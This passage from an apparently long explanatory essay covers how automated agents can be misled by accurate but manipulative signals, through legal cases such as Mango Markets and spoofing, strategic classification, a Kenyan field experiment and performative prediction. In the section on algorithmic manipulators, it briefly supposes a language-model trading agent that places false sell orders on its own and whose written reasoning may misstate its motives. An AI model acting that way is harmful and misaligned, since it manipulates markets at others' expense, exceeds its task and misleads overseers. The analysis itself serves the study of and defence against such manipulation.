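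The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because he found no false statement. Prosecutors had argued that Eisenberg implied his collateral was valuable by pressing the "borrow" button. But the platform measured the collateral's value automatically, and it had no terms of service requiring users to repay. The accuracy of the signal made the attack hard for the software to detect, and it also protected Eisenberg in court.

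The government appealed, and DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* describes its brief of December 22, 2025. In the brief, the government cites the platform's user guide, under which borrowers had to pay interest and keep enough collateral. It also compares Mango's software to the programs banks use to approve loans. It argues that the ruling would upset traditional ideas of fraud if it meant that deceiving such a program was not fraud.

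An AI agent that approves loans or refunds may never ask the customer for a statement, and may instead decide by looking at prices, account histories or reviews. Under a law that requires proof of a false statement, someone who shapes this evidence through real actions might have a defence. Operators could reduce the problem by making users promise in the terms of service not to manipulate the evidence, although this would deter only people whom the courts can reach.

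The defence that the software allowed the conduct also has limits. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the judge considered what Mango's code allowed only when assessing conduct on Mango. He judged Eisenberg's alleged manipulation of MNGO on other platforms by its effect on the broader market.

The prosecution of Anton and James Peraire-Bueno raises the same questions about trading on Ethereum, a blockchain where the order of transactions can decide who profits from them. Prosecutors accuse the brothers of taking $25 million from traders in April 2023 by secretly inserting and reordering transactions, according to Steptoe's *From MIT to Federal Trial*. The traders used bots that scan pending transactions and trade ahead of them. The brothers allegedly attracted these bots with "lure" transactions, then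 reordered the transactions so that the bots' purchases lost their value.

The lures resemble spoofs, since the bots accurately observed them and drew the wrong conclusion about what would follow. But prosecutors say the brothers obtained the details they needed for the reordering by sending a false signature to the software that passed blocks of transactions along. If so, that part of the scheme involved false data and would fall outside the definition of a misleading valid signal.

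The jury could not agree, and the judge declared a mistrial in November 2025. DL News reported that the two sides had clashed over guilty intent. Prosecutors said the brothers could be guilty even if they didn't know their actions were illegal. By early 2026 the defence was relying on Eisenberg's acquittal. DL News' *Court dispatch* describes a hearing at which the defence argued that the lures contained no promise about the order of transactions, and that Ethereum, like Mango, has no terms of service. The judge asked about a penalty that Ethereum had automatically imposed on the brothers. The penalty could be taken as proof that they broke a rule, or as the price of a move the system allows.

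### When the manipulator is a program

Coscia was once asked why his software cancelled large orders when they were about to fill, and he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." This was a weak answer because he had commissioned the program. Someone who owned Byrd's trading algorithm could give a stronger answer, because that algorithm learned to spoof by being rewarded for profit.

The anti-spoofing rule requires a person who intended to cancel the orders, and when an algorithm places them, there may be no such person. A court can't imprison the algorithm. Its owner wanted profit and may not know how the algorithm makes it. Its developer is even further from the orders than Thakkar was. Most of Thakkar's jurors were unwilling to convict him, although the trader who used his software had pleaded guilty to spoofing.

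The CFTC requires some degree of intent "beyond recklessness" even in civil spoofing cases, and criminal cases require that the person acted knowingly. Stephens and colleagues cite an example of reckless trading from the exchange operator CME Group, in which someone takes an algorithm designed for a busy market and runs it unchanged in a quiet one, where it distorts prices by reacting to its own orders. On the CFTC's reading, recklessness of this kind is not spoofing. The same may be true of an owner who deploys a learning algorithm without checking what it has learned.

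An owner who discovers that an algorithm profits from orders it always withdraws, and leaves it running, looks much more like Coscia. This gives owners a reason not to check. US criminal courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge, but that avoidance would be hard to prove against an owner who never checked.

Other laws depend less on intent. The CFTC requires registered firms to supervise their staff diligently, and it can punish a firm for failing to without proving that any spoofing took place. It fined one bank $25 million under this rule after three traders admitted spoofing. The rule covers a firm's employees and its agents in the legal sense. Software probably would not count as such an agent, but the employees who run it would be covered. The rule would not apply to individual customers who use a trading agent at home.

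In cases involving shares, the SEC can use a provision that requires only negligence. Its complaint against Mingran Wang alleges that he acted "knowingly, recklessly, or negligently" under that provision, although his notes made the allegation of negligence unnecessary. Negligence might be all the SEC could prove against the owner of a learning algorithm, and it would lead to civil penalties rather than prison.

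Investigators could also infer an algorithm's purpose from experiments that are impossible with a human trader. They could freeze a copy, replay the same market and change one condition at a time:

- If other traders can't see its orders, does it still place them?
- If it can't cancel, does it still place them?
- When somebody starts to fill a large order, does it withdraw the rest?

An algorithm that stops placing large orders when nobody can see them was probably using them to influence other traders. Testing for this would establish what the orders were for, but not that any person knew their purpose. Investigators would also need the exact version that traded, and an algorithm that keeps learning may have changed by the time they arrive, so regulators could require firms to keep copies.

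Agents built on language models might leave evidence more like Wang's notes. Suppose a customer asks an agent only to buy a share as cheaply as possible, and the agent decides to place false sell orders first. If the agent writes out its reasoning and the brokerage keeps it, investigators could read the plan, though that text might not accurately describe why the agent placed the orders.

Lawmakers could drop the intent requirement and punish patterns of orders instead, whoever or whatever placed them. The law would then cover learning algorithms, but it would have to define the pattern precisely enough to spare honest market makers. A learning algorithm could train against that definition, as the automated search by Nandi and colleagues did against fixed surveillance rules.

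## Strategic classification: decision rules that expect to be gamed

Punishing an adversary requires catching it and proving its intent. An agent could avoid relying on punishment if its decision rule accounted for manipulation, so that an adversary would lose more than it gained by misleading the agent. Strategic classification is the theory of such rules. It was developed for decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a school place, because applicants change what the decision-maker can see about them.

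In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) give the example of a school that learns that pupils do better when their parents own many books. If the school starts admitting pupils on that basis, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. Hardt and colleagues call this gaming, meaning gaining an unintended advantage without dishonesty or rule-breaking. Buying the books meets all four conditions for a misleading valid signal. Parents are allowed to buy books, the count is accurate, the school wrongly infers that the pupil is promising, and the parents bought the books to cause that inference.

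### The model

Each person has features x, such as a test score, and either deserves acceptance (h(x) = 1) or doesn't (h(x) = −1). The two sides then move in order:

1. The designer publishes a rule f, which accepts (1) or rejects (−1) any set of features.
2. Each person sees the rule and may change x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). The best response is the x′ that maximises f(x′) − c(x, x′).
3. The designer's payoff is the share of people for whom f(x′) = h(x).

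The last step compares the decision with the person's original features, so every change counts as gaming in this model. Acceptance raises f by 2, so a rejected person changes their features whenever that costs less than 2. In the examples below, acceptance is worth 1 instead.

Suppose initial scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, people who start at 50 or more deserve acceptance, and anyone will raise their score by up to 10 points to be accepted. A cutoff of 50 then admits everyone who started at 40 or more, so 10% of all decisions are wrong. A designer who expects this sets the cutoff at 60, which only the deserving find worthwhile to reach.

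This works only if the designer has the cost right:

| Real cost of a point | Cutoff | Admits people from | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 40 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 60 | 50 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 60 | 40 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 70 | 50 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 60 | 55 | 5% |

If a point really costs 0.05, people will add up to 20 points to get in, so the cutoff of 60 admits everyone from 40 up and the 10% error returns. If it costs 0.2, the designer turns away deserving people for whom reaching 60 costs too much. Once a point costs less than 0.02, even a cutoff of 100 admits some undeserving people. At 0.01 or less, practically anyone can reach 100, so the score is of little use to the designer.

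Suppose a rule uses several features, and each takes a fixed amount of effort per unit to raise and none to lower. Hardt and colleagues prove that no rule then does better than one that adds up the effort it would take to acquire a person's features and accepts everyone above some total. How well each feature predicted success affects only where the cutoff goes, because applicants will take the easiest route to whatever the rule accepts. A feature that takes no effort to change gets no weight, however informative it was before anyone had a reason to change it.

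For more complicated costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this kind of result to the more modest goal of finding a rule that no small adjustment would improve.

### Orders that are cheap to cancel

The adversary with the 60-lot order gained $20 and stood to lose $9 on each lot if good news arrived before it cancelled. If news has a one in 1,000 chance of arriving each second and the order stands for two seconds, each displayed lot costs the adversary about 1.8 cents on average. It could therefore display about 1,100 lots before the expected cost exceeded the $20 gain. With 10 honest lots on each side of the book, the agent would be safe only if it ignored every imbalance weaker than about −0.98. Honest traders would almost never produce one that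 strong, so the agent would effectively be ignoring the book.

A cancellation fee would make false orders more expensive, and completed trades are expensive to begin with.

An adversary has reason to leave other signals alone because changing them defeats its purpose. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They set the cost of changing each attribute of a message to roughly match the revenue a spammer would lose by changing it. A spammer can easily reword a message, but removing the link makes it useless. Their rule beat a standard classifier even when the cost estimates were substantially wrong and there was only a little gaming. A spoofer is similarly constrained because it must eventually make the real trade that its false orders were meant to improve.

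### Who pays for a stricter rule

The cutoff of 60 eliminates the designer's errors, but deserving people who score between 50 and 60 must now spend 0.5 on average to qualify. With the cutoff at 50, undeserving people who scored between 40 and 50 spent the same amount. The stricter rule therefore doesn't reduce the total spent on gaming, but shifts it to people who would have qualified without gaming under the lower cutoff. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) shows that more conservative rules help the institution but leave the people it judges worse off.

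The burden is also unequal when some people can change their features more easily than others. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) examines this problem. Suppose raising a score by one point costs 0.1 for half of the applicants and 0.05 for the other half, perhaps because they can afford a tutor. No cutoff now classifies everyone correctly. At 60, the designer wrongly admits people from the second group who score between 40 and 50. At 70, the designer wrongly rejects people from the first group who score between 50 and 60. Every cutoff from 60 to 70 makes the same share of wrong decisions, 5%, so the designer can't use accuracy alone to decide which group should bear them.

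Honest traders face the same problem as deserving applicants. If an agent responds only to very large orders, a fund that really wants to sell has to reveal more of its planned sale before the agent responds.

### Giving manipulable data less weight

Many agents estimate a quantity rather than accept or reject, and they must decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence. Frankel and Kartik argue in *Improving Information* that a designer should give manipulable data less weight than seems best once the designer has seen the data.

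A small example shows why. A lender wants to estimate how reliable its customers are. Reliability varies between people with a variance of 1, and without incentives their behaviour reveals it exactly. The lender's estimate is w times the observed behaviour. Customers want a high estimate, and each shifts their behaviour by w times their ability to game. This ability also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to reliability. The lender can subtract the average shift, just as Holmstrom's employers subtract the effort they expect, but it can't tell who shifted more than average. Its mean squared error is

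error = (1 − w)² + w⁴

The first term comes from giving too little weight to real differences between customers, and the second from their unequal ability to game.

| Weight w | Error | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | The lender ignores behaviour |
| 1 | 1.00 | The lender assumes nobody games |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | The weight fits the data it produces |
| 0.59 | 0.29 | The best weight the lender can commit to |

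The best weight, 0.59, is hard to stick to. Customers game less at that weight, so their behaviour becomes more informative, and the weight that best fits the lender's data is then 0.74. If the lender switches to 0.74, customers game more and the error rises to 0.37.

Frankel and Kartik name Google's search rankings, Amazon's product rankings and government benefits as settings where one designer can commit to a rule. In competitive lending, by contrast, the market settles on whatever weight fits the current data. A market maker is probably closer to the competitive lender. If it deliberately gave orders too little weight, competitors could offer better prices whenever the orders were informative.

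### Gaming and real improvement

So far, raising a score has not made anyone more qualified. If applicants raise their scores by learning the subject, a cutoff of 50 leads everyone who starts at 40 or above to study until they qualify, and every decision is correct. The cutoff of 60 is then harmful, because people between 40 and 50 who could have become qualified give up. A designer therefore needs to know whether changing a feature changes what it is supposed to measure. Buying books, for example, doesn't improve a pupil's prospects if nobody reads them. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) treats this as a question of cause and effect.

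The abstract of *Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior* reports that if some reasonable rule can lead people to put in a particular kind of real effort, a simple weighted sum of their features can too. But a single test can't make people study if cheating earns the same points with less effort.

Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) find in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* that a series of tests can sometimes make learning more worthwhile than cheating. Suppose a student is 10 points short on each of three tests, and each point takes 0.1 units of effort to learn or 0.05 to fake. Faking all three tests takes 1.5 units. Learning the material once takes 1.0, provided the student remembers it. In the paper's model, knowledge fades, the tests get harder and the rewards grow. If the difficulty rises in small steps, people who never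 cheat can do better in the long run than people who never study. If the steps are badly chosen, completely unqualified people can reach very high levels.

A shopping agent could use the same idea by judging sellers on years of sales. A toy maker would then need to improve its toy only once, but would have to find flattering reviews for every new batch of a bad toy. The idea doesn't work for spoofing, because more effort doesn't make a false sell order more genuine.

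### A field experiment in Kenya

Most of this theory had never been tested on real people with a reason to game the decision rules. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested it with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Lenders in Kenya commonly use phone records to decide who gets a small loan, and borrowers try to work out what the lenders reward. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

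The researchers couldn't legally make loans, so they built an app that recorded how people used their phones and paid them according to what it inferred. Each week, participants received one of three kinds of offer:

- In control weeks, the payment didn't depend on what they did. This showed their natural behaviour.
- In simple weeks, the app paid for one behaviour, for instance 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. This showed how easily people could change it.
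- In complex weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had, for example, a high income.

People adjusted some behaviours much more readily than others. The researchers assumed that the cost of a change grows with its square, so that

change in behaviour = reward per action / cost coefficient

They estimate that a reward of one cent per text leads a typical person to send about 29 more texts a week, while one cent per call leads to only about two more calls. Incoming messages and calls were harder to change than outgoing ones. Gaming was also twice as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability as for someone at the 10th.

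The researchers then compared two kinds of rule in the complex weeks. The standard rule used LASSO, a common statistical method that keeps only a few predictors, and was based on the assumption that people would behave as they had in control weeks. The robust rule used the estimated costs to account for how people would change their behavior in response. For income, the standard rule deducted about 0.4 cents for each text sent and added 0.6 cents for each call made. The robust rule cut the deduction for texts to about 0.1 cents, added a similar deduction for evening texts, and left the reward for calls almost unchanged.

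Some participants learned only what the app was meant to predict. Others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed how much they would earn for different behaviour. The table gives the typical error in payments across all the predicted characteristics.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Participants didn't know the formula | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants knew the formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |

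When participants knew the formula, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's, a statistically significant difference. For income alone, the difference was $0.19 and could easily have been due to chance. Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The published robust rule's error was only 9.3% higher than the secret standard rule's, so planning for gaming removed more than half of the increase in error from publishing.

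In some cases, there was little information to protect from gaming. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, so paying everyone the same amount, which nobody could have gamed, would have produced an error only about 1.3% larger than the best prediction from ungamed data. Other targets, such as how many texts participants had sent in their first control week, were presumably easier to predict. The participants were also ordinary people with at most about $10 a week at stake, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the robust rule would do against someone like the fraudster with the SIM cards.

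### How wrong the costs can be

Few designers can run an experiment like this first, so they will often have to guess the costs. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the work, simulates what happens when the guess is bad. With the correct costs, the robust rule had a squared error of 1.9. When the designer assumed the costs were twice their true size and ignored how changing one behaviour affects the cost of changing another, the error rose to 10.8. This was still far below the standard rule's 3,961, but the simulation's parameters imply that predicting the average for everyone would have done slightly better, with an error of about 10.

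Rough estimates did better in a test based on the Kenyan data. The researchers asked 171 people, including academics and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. Their guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. But figures in an appendix by Björkegren and colleagues (2026) imply that a rule for income based on the guesses would achieve about four fifths of the improvement that the measured costs allow. For intelligence, the guesses made almost no difference. These are model predictions, since nobody deployed the rules based on guesses.

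The costs of gaming a rule also change, sometimes because of the rule itself. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives the example of US colleges that stopped requiring test scores during the COVID-19 pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. If a college brought the test back, applicants could game it more cheaply than before. The paper's method chooses this year's rule by considering the worst costs it might lead to next year. In simulations based partly on admissions data, this made the first year's decisions somewhat worse but reduced the total error over both years. Part of the gain came from changing future costs in a way that made gaming harder.

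The method still assumes that the designer knows the adversary's current costs. In markets, those costs can fall abruptly even if the rule stays the same. For example, Michael Coscia paid a programmer once and could then run his decoy program tens of thousands of times.

### People who don't calculate

The model also assumes that people game the rule exactly when doing so leaves them better off. In the example with a cutoff of 60, this would leave nobody with a score between 50 and 60 and a crowd at exactly 60. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, object that perfectly rational people would produce sudden jumps in the data that often don't appear in practice.

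*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a rule designed for rational people can fail. Over-defence means guarding against gaming that doesn't happen, because some people dread what they would have to give up more than they value the gain, or feel too far from the cutoff to try. Under-defence means guarding too little against people who go further than the gain justifies, for example because they overrate a small chance of success.

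A stricter cutoff can lose its whole benefit if it assumes more gaming than actually occurs. Suppose only 30% of the people who could profitably game their way to the cutoff do so. A cutoff of 50 then wrongly admits 3% of all applicants, while a cutoff of 60 wrongly rejects 7%. The stricter cutoff is better only if more than half of the people who could profitably game do so.

The Kenyan results point the same way. The researchers' model predicted that publishing the standard rules would produce an error of $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. People gamed these rules much less effectively than predicted. Software may be closer to the rational ideal. A trading algorithm isn't loss-averse unless someone designs it to be, and an automated search like the one in *TradeGauntlet* continues until it finds a profitable strategy. A designer who expects both human and automated adversaries can't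 assume that they will respond alike.

### Secret and random rules

Keeping the formula secret worked well in Kenya. Among participants who didn't know it, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went against what the rule rewarded. Those who saw the formula moved in the direction the rule rewarded in 75% of cases, although few of the individual changes were statistically significant.

Hardt and colleagues nonetheless call secrecy "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can infer a rule from its decisions, as the fraudster in Kenya did. An AI agent may be especially exposed if an adversary can test it thousands of times or run a copy of it. In some settings, the law or the people affected also demand an explanation.

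A designer can publish the rule but leave the outcome partly to chance. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) models rules that give each set of features a probability of acceptance. In the running example, suppose the designer secretly chooses a cutoff of 55 or 65 with equal probability. People below 50 no longer try to reach 55, because a 50% chance of acceptance isn't worth what they would have to spend. People between 50 and 60 are accepted half the time, so 5% of decisions are wrong. Applicants spend half as much on gaming as they would with a fixed cutoff of 60. A fixed cutoff of 55 would produce the same share of errors without reducing that spending.

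Hiding the draw works less well for a designer who has to learn the right rule from one applicant after another. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) builds on an earlier finding that such a designer should announce each draw before the applicant responds. The rate of avoidable mistakes can then fall towards zero, whereas with hidden draws it may stay steady forever.

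In one of their methods, the designer occasionally announces that it will accept the next applicant whatever their features. That applicant has no reason to game, so the designer sees their true features and can discard rules that would have misjudged them. With 1,000 candidate rules, one of them perfect, and 10,000 applicants, the designer would make this announcement about 2.6% of the time.

Even then, Hutton and colleagues prove, the minimum number of mistakes already known for fixed rules also applies to random ones over a long enough run. Their designer also has to know which changes each applicant can make. Without that knowledge, they note, the number of mistakes may grow in proportion to the number of candidate rules.

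### Adversaries who want something else

Everyone in the basic model wants to be accepted, so the designer can respond to gaming by raising the cutoff. An AI agent's adversaries often want different things from it. For example, some spoofers want a market maker to lower its price, while others want it to raise the price.

*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) extends the model to people who prefer different outcomes. Its published version gives the example of testing for a disease, where people who could work from home or take leave wanted a test, while some people on low incomes without leave avoided one for fear of losing their pay. The paper also criticises the cost functions for which Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method, because they imply that, for any two sets of features, changing from one to the other is free in at least one direction.

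Suppose that half of the people in the running example want to be selected and half want to avoid it, and that changing one's score by a point costs 0.1 in either direction. With a cutoff of 50, people who want to be selected succeed if they start at 40 or above, and people who want to avoid it succeed if they start below 60. A tenth of each group gets the wrong decision. Raising the cutoff to 60 corrects every error in the first group but doubles the errors in the second. No cutoff can bring the total error rate below 10%, even though the designer knows everyone's costs exactly. To do better, the designer would also have to know which outcome each person wants.

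A trading agent can respond to two-sided manipulation by setting a stricter cutoff on each side, so that it acts only on strong imbalances. This fails for the same reason as before if orders are cheap to display.

Agents with many possible actions are even harder to protect. An adversary may want a trading agent to buy, sell, widen its quotes or stop trading, and the value of each outcome may depend on what else the adversary owns. By contrast, the blocker that lay on the ground only needed the runner to fall over. A designer can estimate what it would cost to obtain an undeserved refund and set the rule accordingly, but KataGo's developers couldn't have done this for the ring attack because they didn't know that their program misread rings.

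## Performative prediction: retraining on data the adversary has shaped

After KataGo's developers saw the ring attack, they retrained the program on positions from it. Retraining on recent data is the usual remedy when a model stops working, but each new version changes how people behave, which changes the data for the next version.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a theory of this loop. A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. This can happen without anyone manipulating anything. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that recommends the fastest route until so many drivers take it that it is no longer the fastest. The theory also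 covers people who game a decision rule, but as the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes, it assumes that their response is smooth instead of deriving it from their goals and costs.

### Stable and optimal models

Training a model sets its parameters, written θ. Once someone deploys the model, the data follow a distribution D(θ), which depends on the model. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on one item of data z, for instance by its squared error. Perdomo and colleagues define two goals:

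- A stable model has the lowest average loss on the data that it produces itself. Retraining on those data gives back the same model.
- An optimal model has the lowest average loss after the world has reacted. The comparison is with every other model on the data that the other model would have produced.

In symbols,

stable: θ_S minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θ_S)

optimal: θ_O minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θ)

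Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. In a version with round numbers, if a model predicts that the probability of heads is q, the true probability becomes 0.7 + 0.25(q − 0.5).

| Model | Predicted chance | True chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
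| Optimal | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The optimal model overestimates the chance of heads, because a high prediction makes heads more common, which makes the coin easier to predict. Retraining would remove this error by lowering the prediction to 80%, then to 77.5%, and eventually to 76.7%.

Retraining can also undo a rule that resists gaming. In the earlier example with a cutoff of 60, nobody ends up with a score between 50 and 60, so a cutoff of 55 would fit the new data equally well. If retraining picks 55, undeserving people who start at 45 or above can get in by gaming their scores.

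*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* relates a stable model to an equilibrium in game theory, and an optimal model to the best choice for a designer who moves first and anticipates the response. Optimal models are harder to find because the designer has to know how the world would react to models they have never deployed. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that a designer can use the data a model produced to check whether it is stable, but not whether it is optimal.

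### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model, wherever it starts, if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move on average when the parameters move by one unit. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from the best one. The smoothness constant β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

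Suppose a model predicts a single number, θ, which starts at zero, and the data have an average of 10 + εθ. Each retraining sets θ to the average of the latest data. With squared error, γ and β are equal, so retraining settles if ε is below 1.

| Round of retraining | Prediction if ε = 0.5 | Prediction if ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 |
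| Eventually | Approaches 20 | Grows without limit |

A stable model exists even when ε is 1.2. If the model predicted −50, the data would average 10 − 60 = −50. Retraining moves the model away from this point, but we can find it with simple algebra.

With many parameters, there may be no such shortcut. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proves that just above the threshold, finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Nobody knows an efficient method for that problem. The result holds even when the loss is squared error and the data shift linearly with the model. In the worst case, any method that learns about the world by retraining needs exponentially many rounds.

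### An adversary that waits

The theorem assumes that the same model always produces the same data and that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. These assumptions may be reasonable for a large crowd of borrowers, but an adversary can violate both.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining may never settle if outcomes react abruptly to predictions. In their example, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than 1/2, and 0 otherwise. No stable model exists, and the retrained model alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. The market maker in the first example cycles in the same way if it retrains, because false orders appear only while it relies on the order book.

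An adversary can profit from this cycle by waiting. Suppose again that following a genuine signal saves the agent $10 and following a false one costs it $20. The agent sees 1,000 genuine signals each month and retrains on the previous month's data.

| Month | What the agent learned from last month | False signals | Agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signals are unreliable | 0 | $0 |
| 2 | Signals are reliable | 1,000 | −$10,000 |
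| 3 | Signals are unreliable | 0 | $0 |
| 4 | Signals are reliable | 1,000 | −$10,000 |

The agent loses $5,000 a month on average. On the same four months of data, it would have broken even if it had always followed the signals or always ignored them. Retraining does worse than either fixed rule here because each month the agent uses the rule that suited the previous month.

The adversary can also deceive only when the stakes are high. A supplier might deliver honestly on 99 orders that each earn the buyer $10, then cheat on one that costs the buyer $2,000. A model trained on all 100 orders correctly rates the supplier as 99% reliable, but the buyer has lost $1,010 overall. Adding order size to the model's inputs would help only if the training data included enough large orders to learn from.

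### Randomising over past models

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid assumptions about the response to a deployed model by letting the designer randomise. The designer runs a no-regret learner, whose average loss over time becomes no worse than that of the best single model on the same data, and picks at random among its successive models. This mixture is stable, meaning that no single model would do better on average on the data the mixture produces. A similar guarantee holds when the response depends on the whole history of deployed models, so it covers an adversary that waits.

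Retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest batch, is a no-regret method for losses with enough curvature, such as the squared error in the abrupt example. The predictions in that example become 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching 1/2. In the monthly example, a no-regret learner couldn't keep losing $5,000 a month, because ignoring the signals always earns zero.

But the guaranteed performance is no better than that of the best fixed model on data the adversary has shaped. Farina and Perdomo note that in some cases a stable solution has the highest possible loss. For example, in a variant of the coin where a prediction of q makes the true chance 0.5 + 0.8(q − 0.5), retraining from a prediction of 100% gives 90%, then 82%, and ends at 50%. That final prediction is perfectly calibrated, but its squared error is 0.25, the highest of any prediction. A constant prediction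 of 100% would have a squared error of 0.10.

The market maker's equilibrium with the adversary has the same weakness, since it is stable but leaves the order book worthless to the market maker.

### Who leads and who follows

How often the agent retrains also affects what the adversary does. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) compares designers that update more slowly than people adapt with designers that update faster. In both cases, the slower side leads and the faster side responds. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers write emails that get past that filter. If the filter retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week, spammers do better to choose emails that will still work after the filter has retrained on them.

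An adversary that leads can exploit retraining or automatic updating. Zrnic and colleagues cite research on ride-hailing drivers who logged off together, waited for the app to raise fares, and then logged back on. This is a misleading valid signal because drivers are allowed to log off and the app correctly counts how many are online, but it wrongly infers that few are willing to work, as the drivers intended.

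The designer can still do better by following. In one model from Zrnic and colleagues, people can raise a feature by up to 2 units to get a higher prediction. If the designer leads, people raise the feature by the full 2 units, the designer gives it a weight of 0.2, and their predictions rise by 0.4. If people lead, they raise it by only 1 unit, because a larger change would reduce the feature's weight in the retrained model. The weight is then 0.5, so their predictions rise by 0.5, and the designer's extra loss is 0.25 instead of 0.4.

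This example depends on two assumptions. The first is that the designer can't subtract the average shift, as Holmstrom's employers do, because subtracting it would remove all of the extra loss. The second is that people act as a group or that there is a single large adversary, because one spammer among thousands barely affects the retrained filter and so has no reason to hold back.

In trading, an agent's retraining rate should be compared with how often an adversary changes its method, which can be much less often than it places orders. Coscia's program completed a round in less than a second, but he used it for about ten weeks, so an agent that retrained every night would have adapted faster than he did. Zrnic and colleagues assume that people adapt at a fixed pace, which the designer can measure, but an adversary that searched for new methods automatically could speed up whenever the agent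 did.

### Models that retrain on one another

In a market, many models may retrain on data that they have all influenced. Suppose two trading programs each predict the average of their own data, which equals 10, plus 0.5 times the program's own prediction, plus 0.6 times the other's. Either program would settle at 20 if the other always predicted zero. When both retrain, their predictions run 10, 21, 33.1 and keep growing.

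Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, find the general condition for retraining to settle. They put the influence of every model on every other into a table, the reflexivity matrix, after adjusting for the curvature of each model's loss. The spectral radius of this matrix is the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance each round in the long run, and retraining settles if it is below 1. For the two programs, the spectral radius is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. If only one program influenced the other, it would be 0.5, and both would settle however strong that influence was.

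An earlier test combined all the influences into a single number, which hid this structure. If four models form a ring and each affects only the next, with a strength of 0.8, the combined number is 1.6 and the test can't guarantee that the models will settle. They will settle, however, because the spectral radius is 0.8.

Above the threshold, Mahrous and Di Pietro construct noisy systems in which the models' combined loss grows in proportion to time, whatever learning method they use. The proof covers a limited period, about 50 rounds at a spectral radius of 1.01, and doesn't show that every system above the threshold fails. The threshold is also hard to measure in a real market, because it depends on how one firm's model would have changed if another firm had deployed a different one, and the same news often changes both firms' models.

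They suggest damping, in which a model moves only part of the way towards its newly trained version. This works when models overshoot. Suppose the data have mean 10 − 1.2θ, where θ is the model's current parameter. Starting from θ = 0, full retraining gives 10, −2, 12.4 and −4.9, while half steps give 5, 4.5 and 4.55, close to the stable value. But if the mean is 10 + 1.2θ, θ keeps growing under full retraining, and half steps only slow that growth.

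The designer can also penalise large parameters, which increases the curvature of the loss. In the case with ε = 1.2, adding θ²/4 to a loss of half the squared error makes the predictions settle at 33.3. The data then average 50, so the predictions are stable but permanently 16.7 too low.

### Prediction intervals that survive deployment

An agent that can't avoid errors might still estimate their size. Conformal prediction does this by testing a trained model on fresh cases and finding, for example, the margin that covers 90% of its errors. The method is reliable if future cases come from the same distribution as the test cases, but deploying the model can change that distribution.

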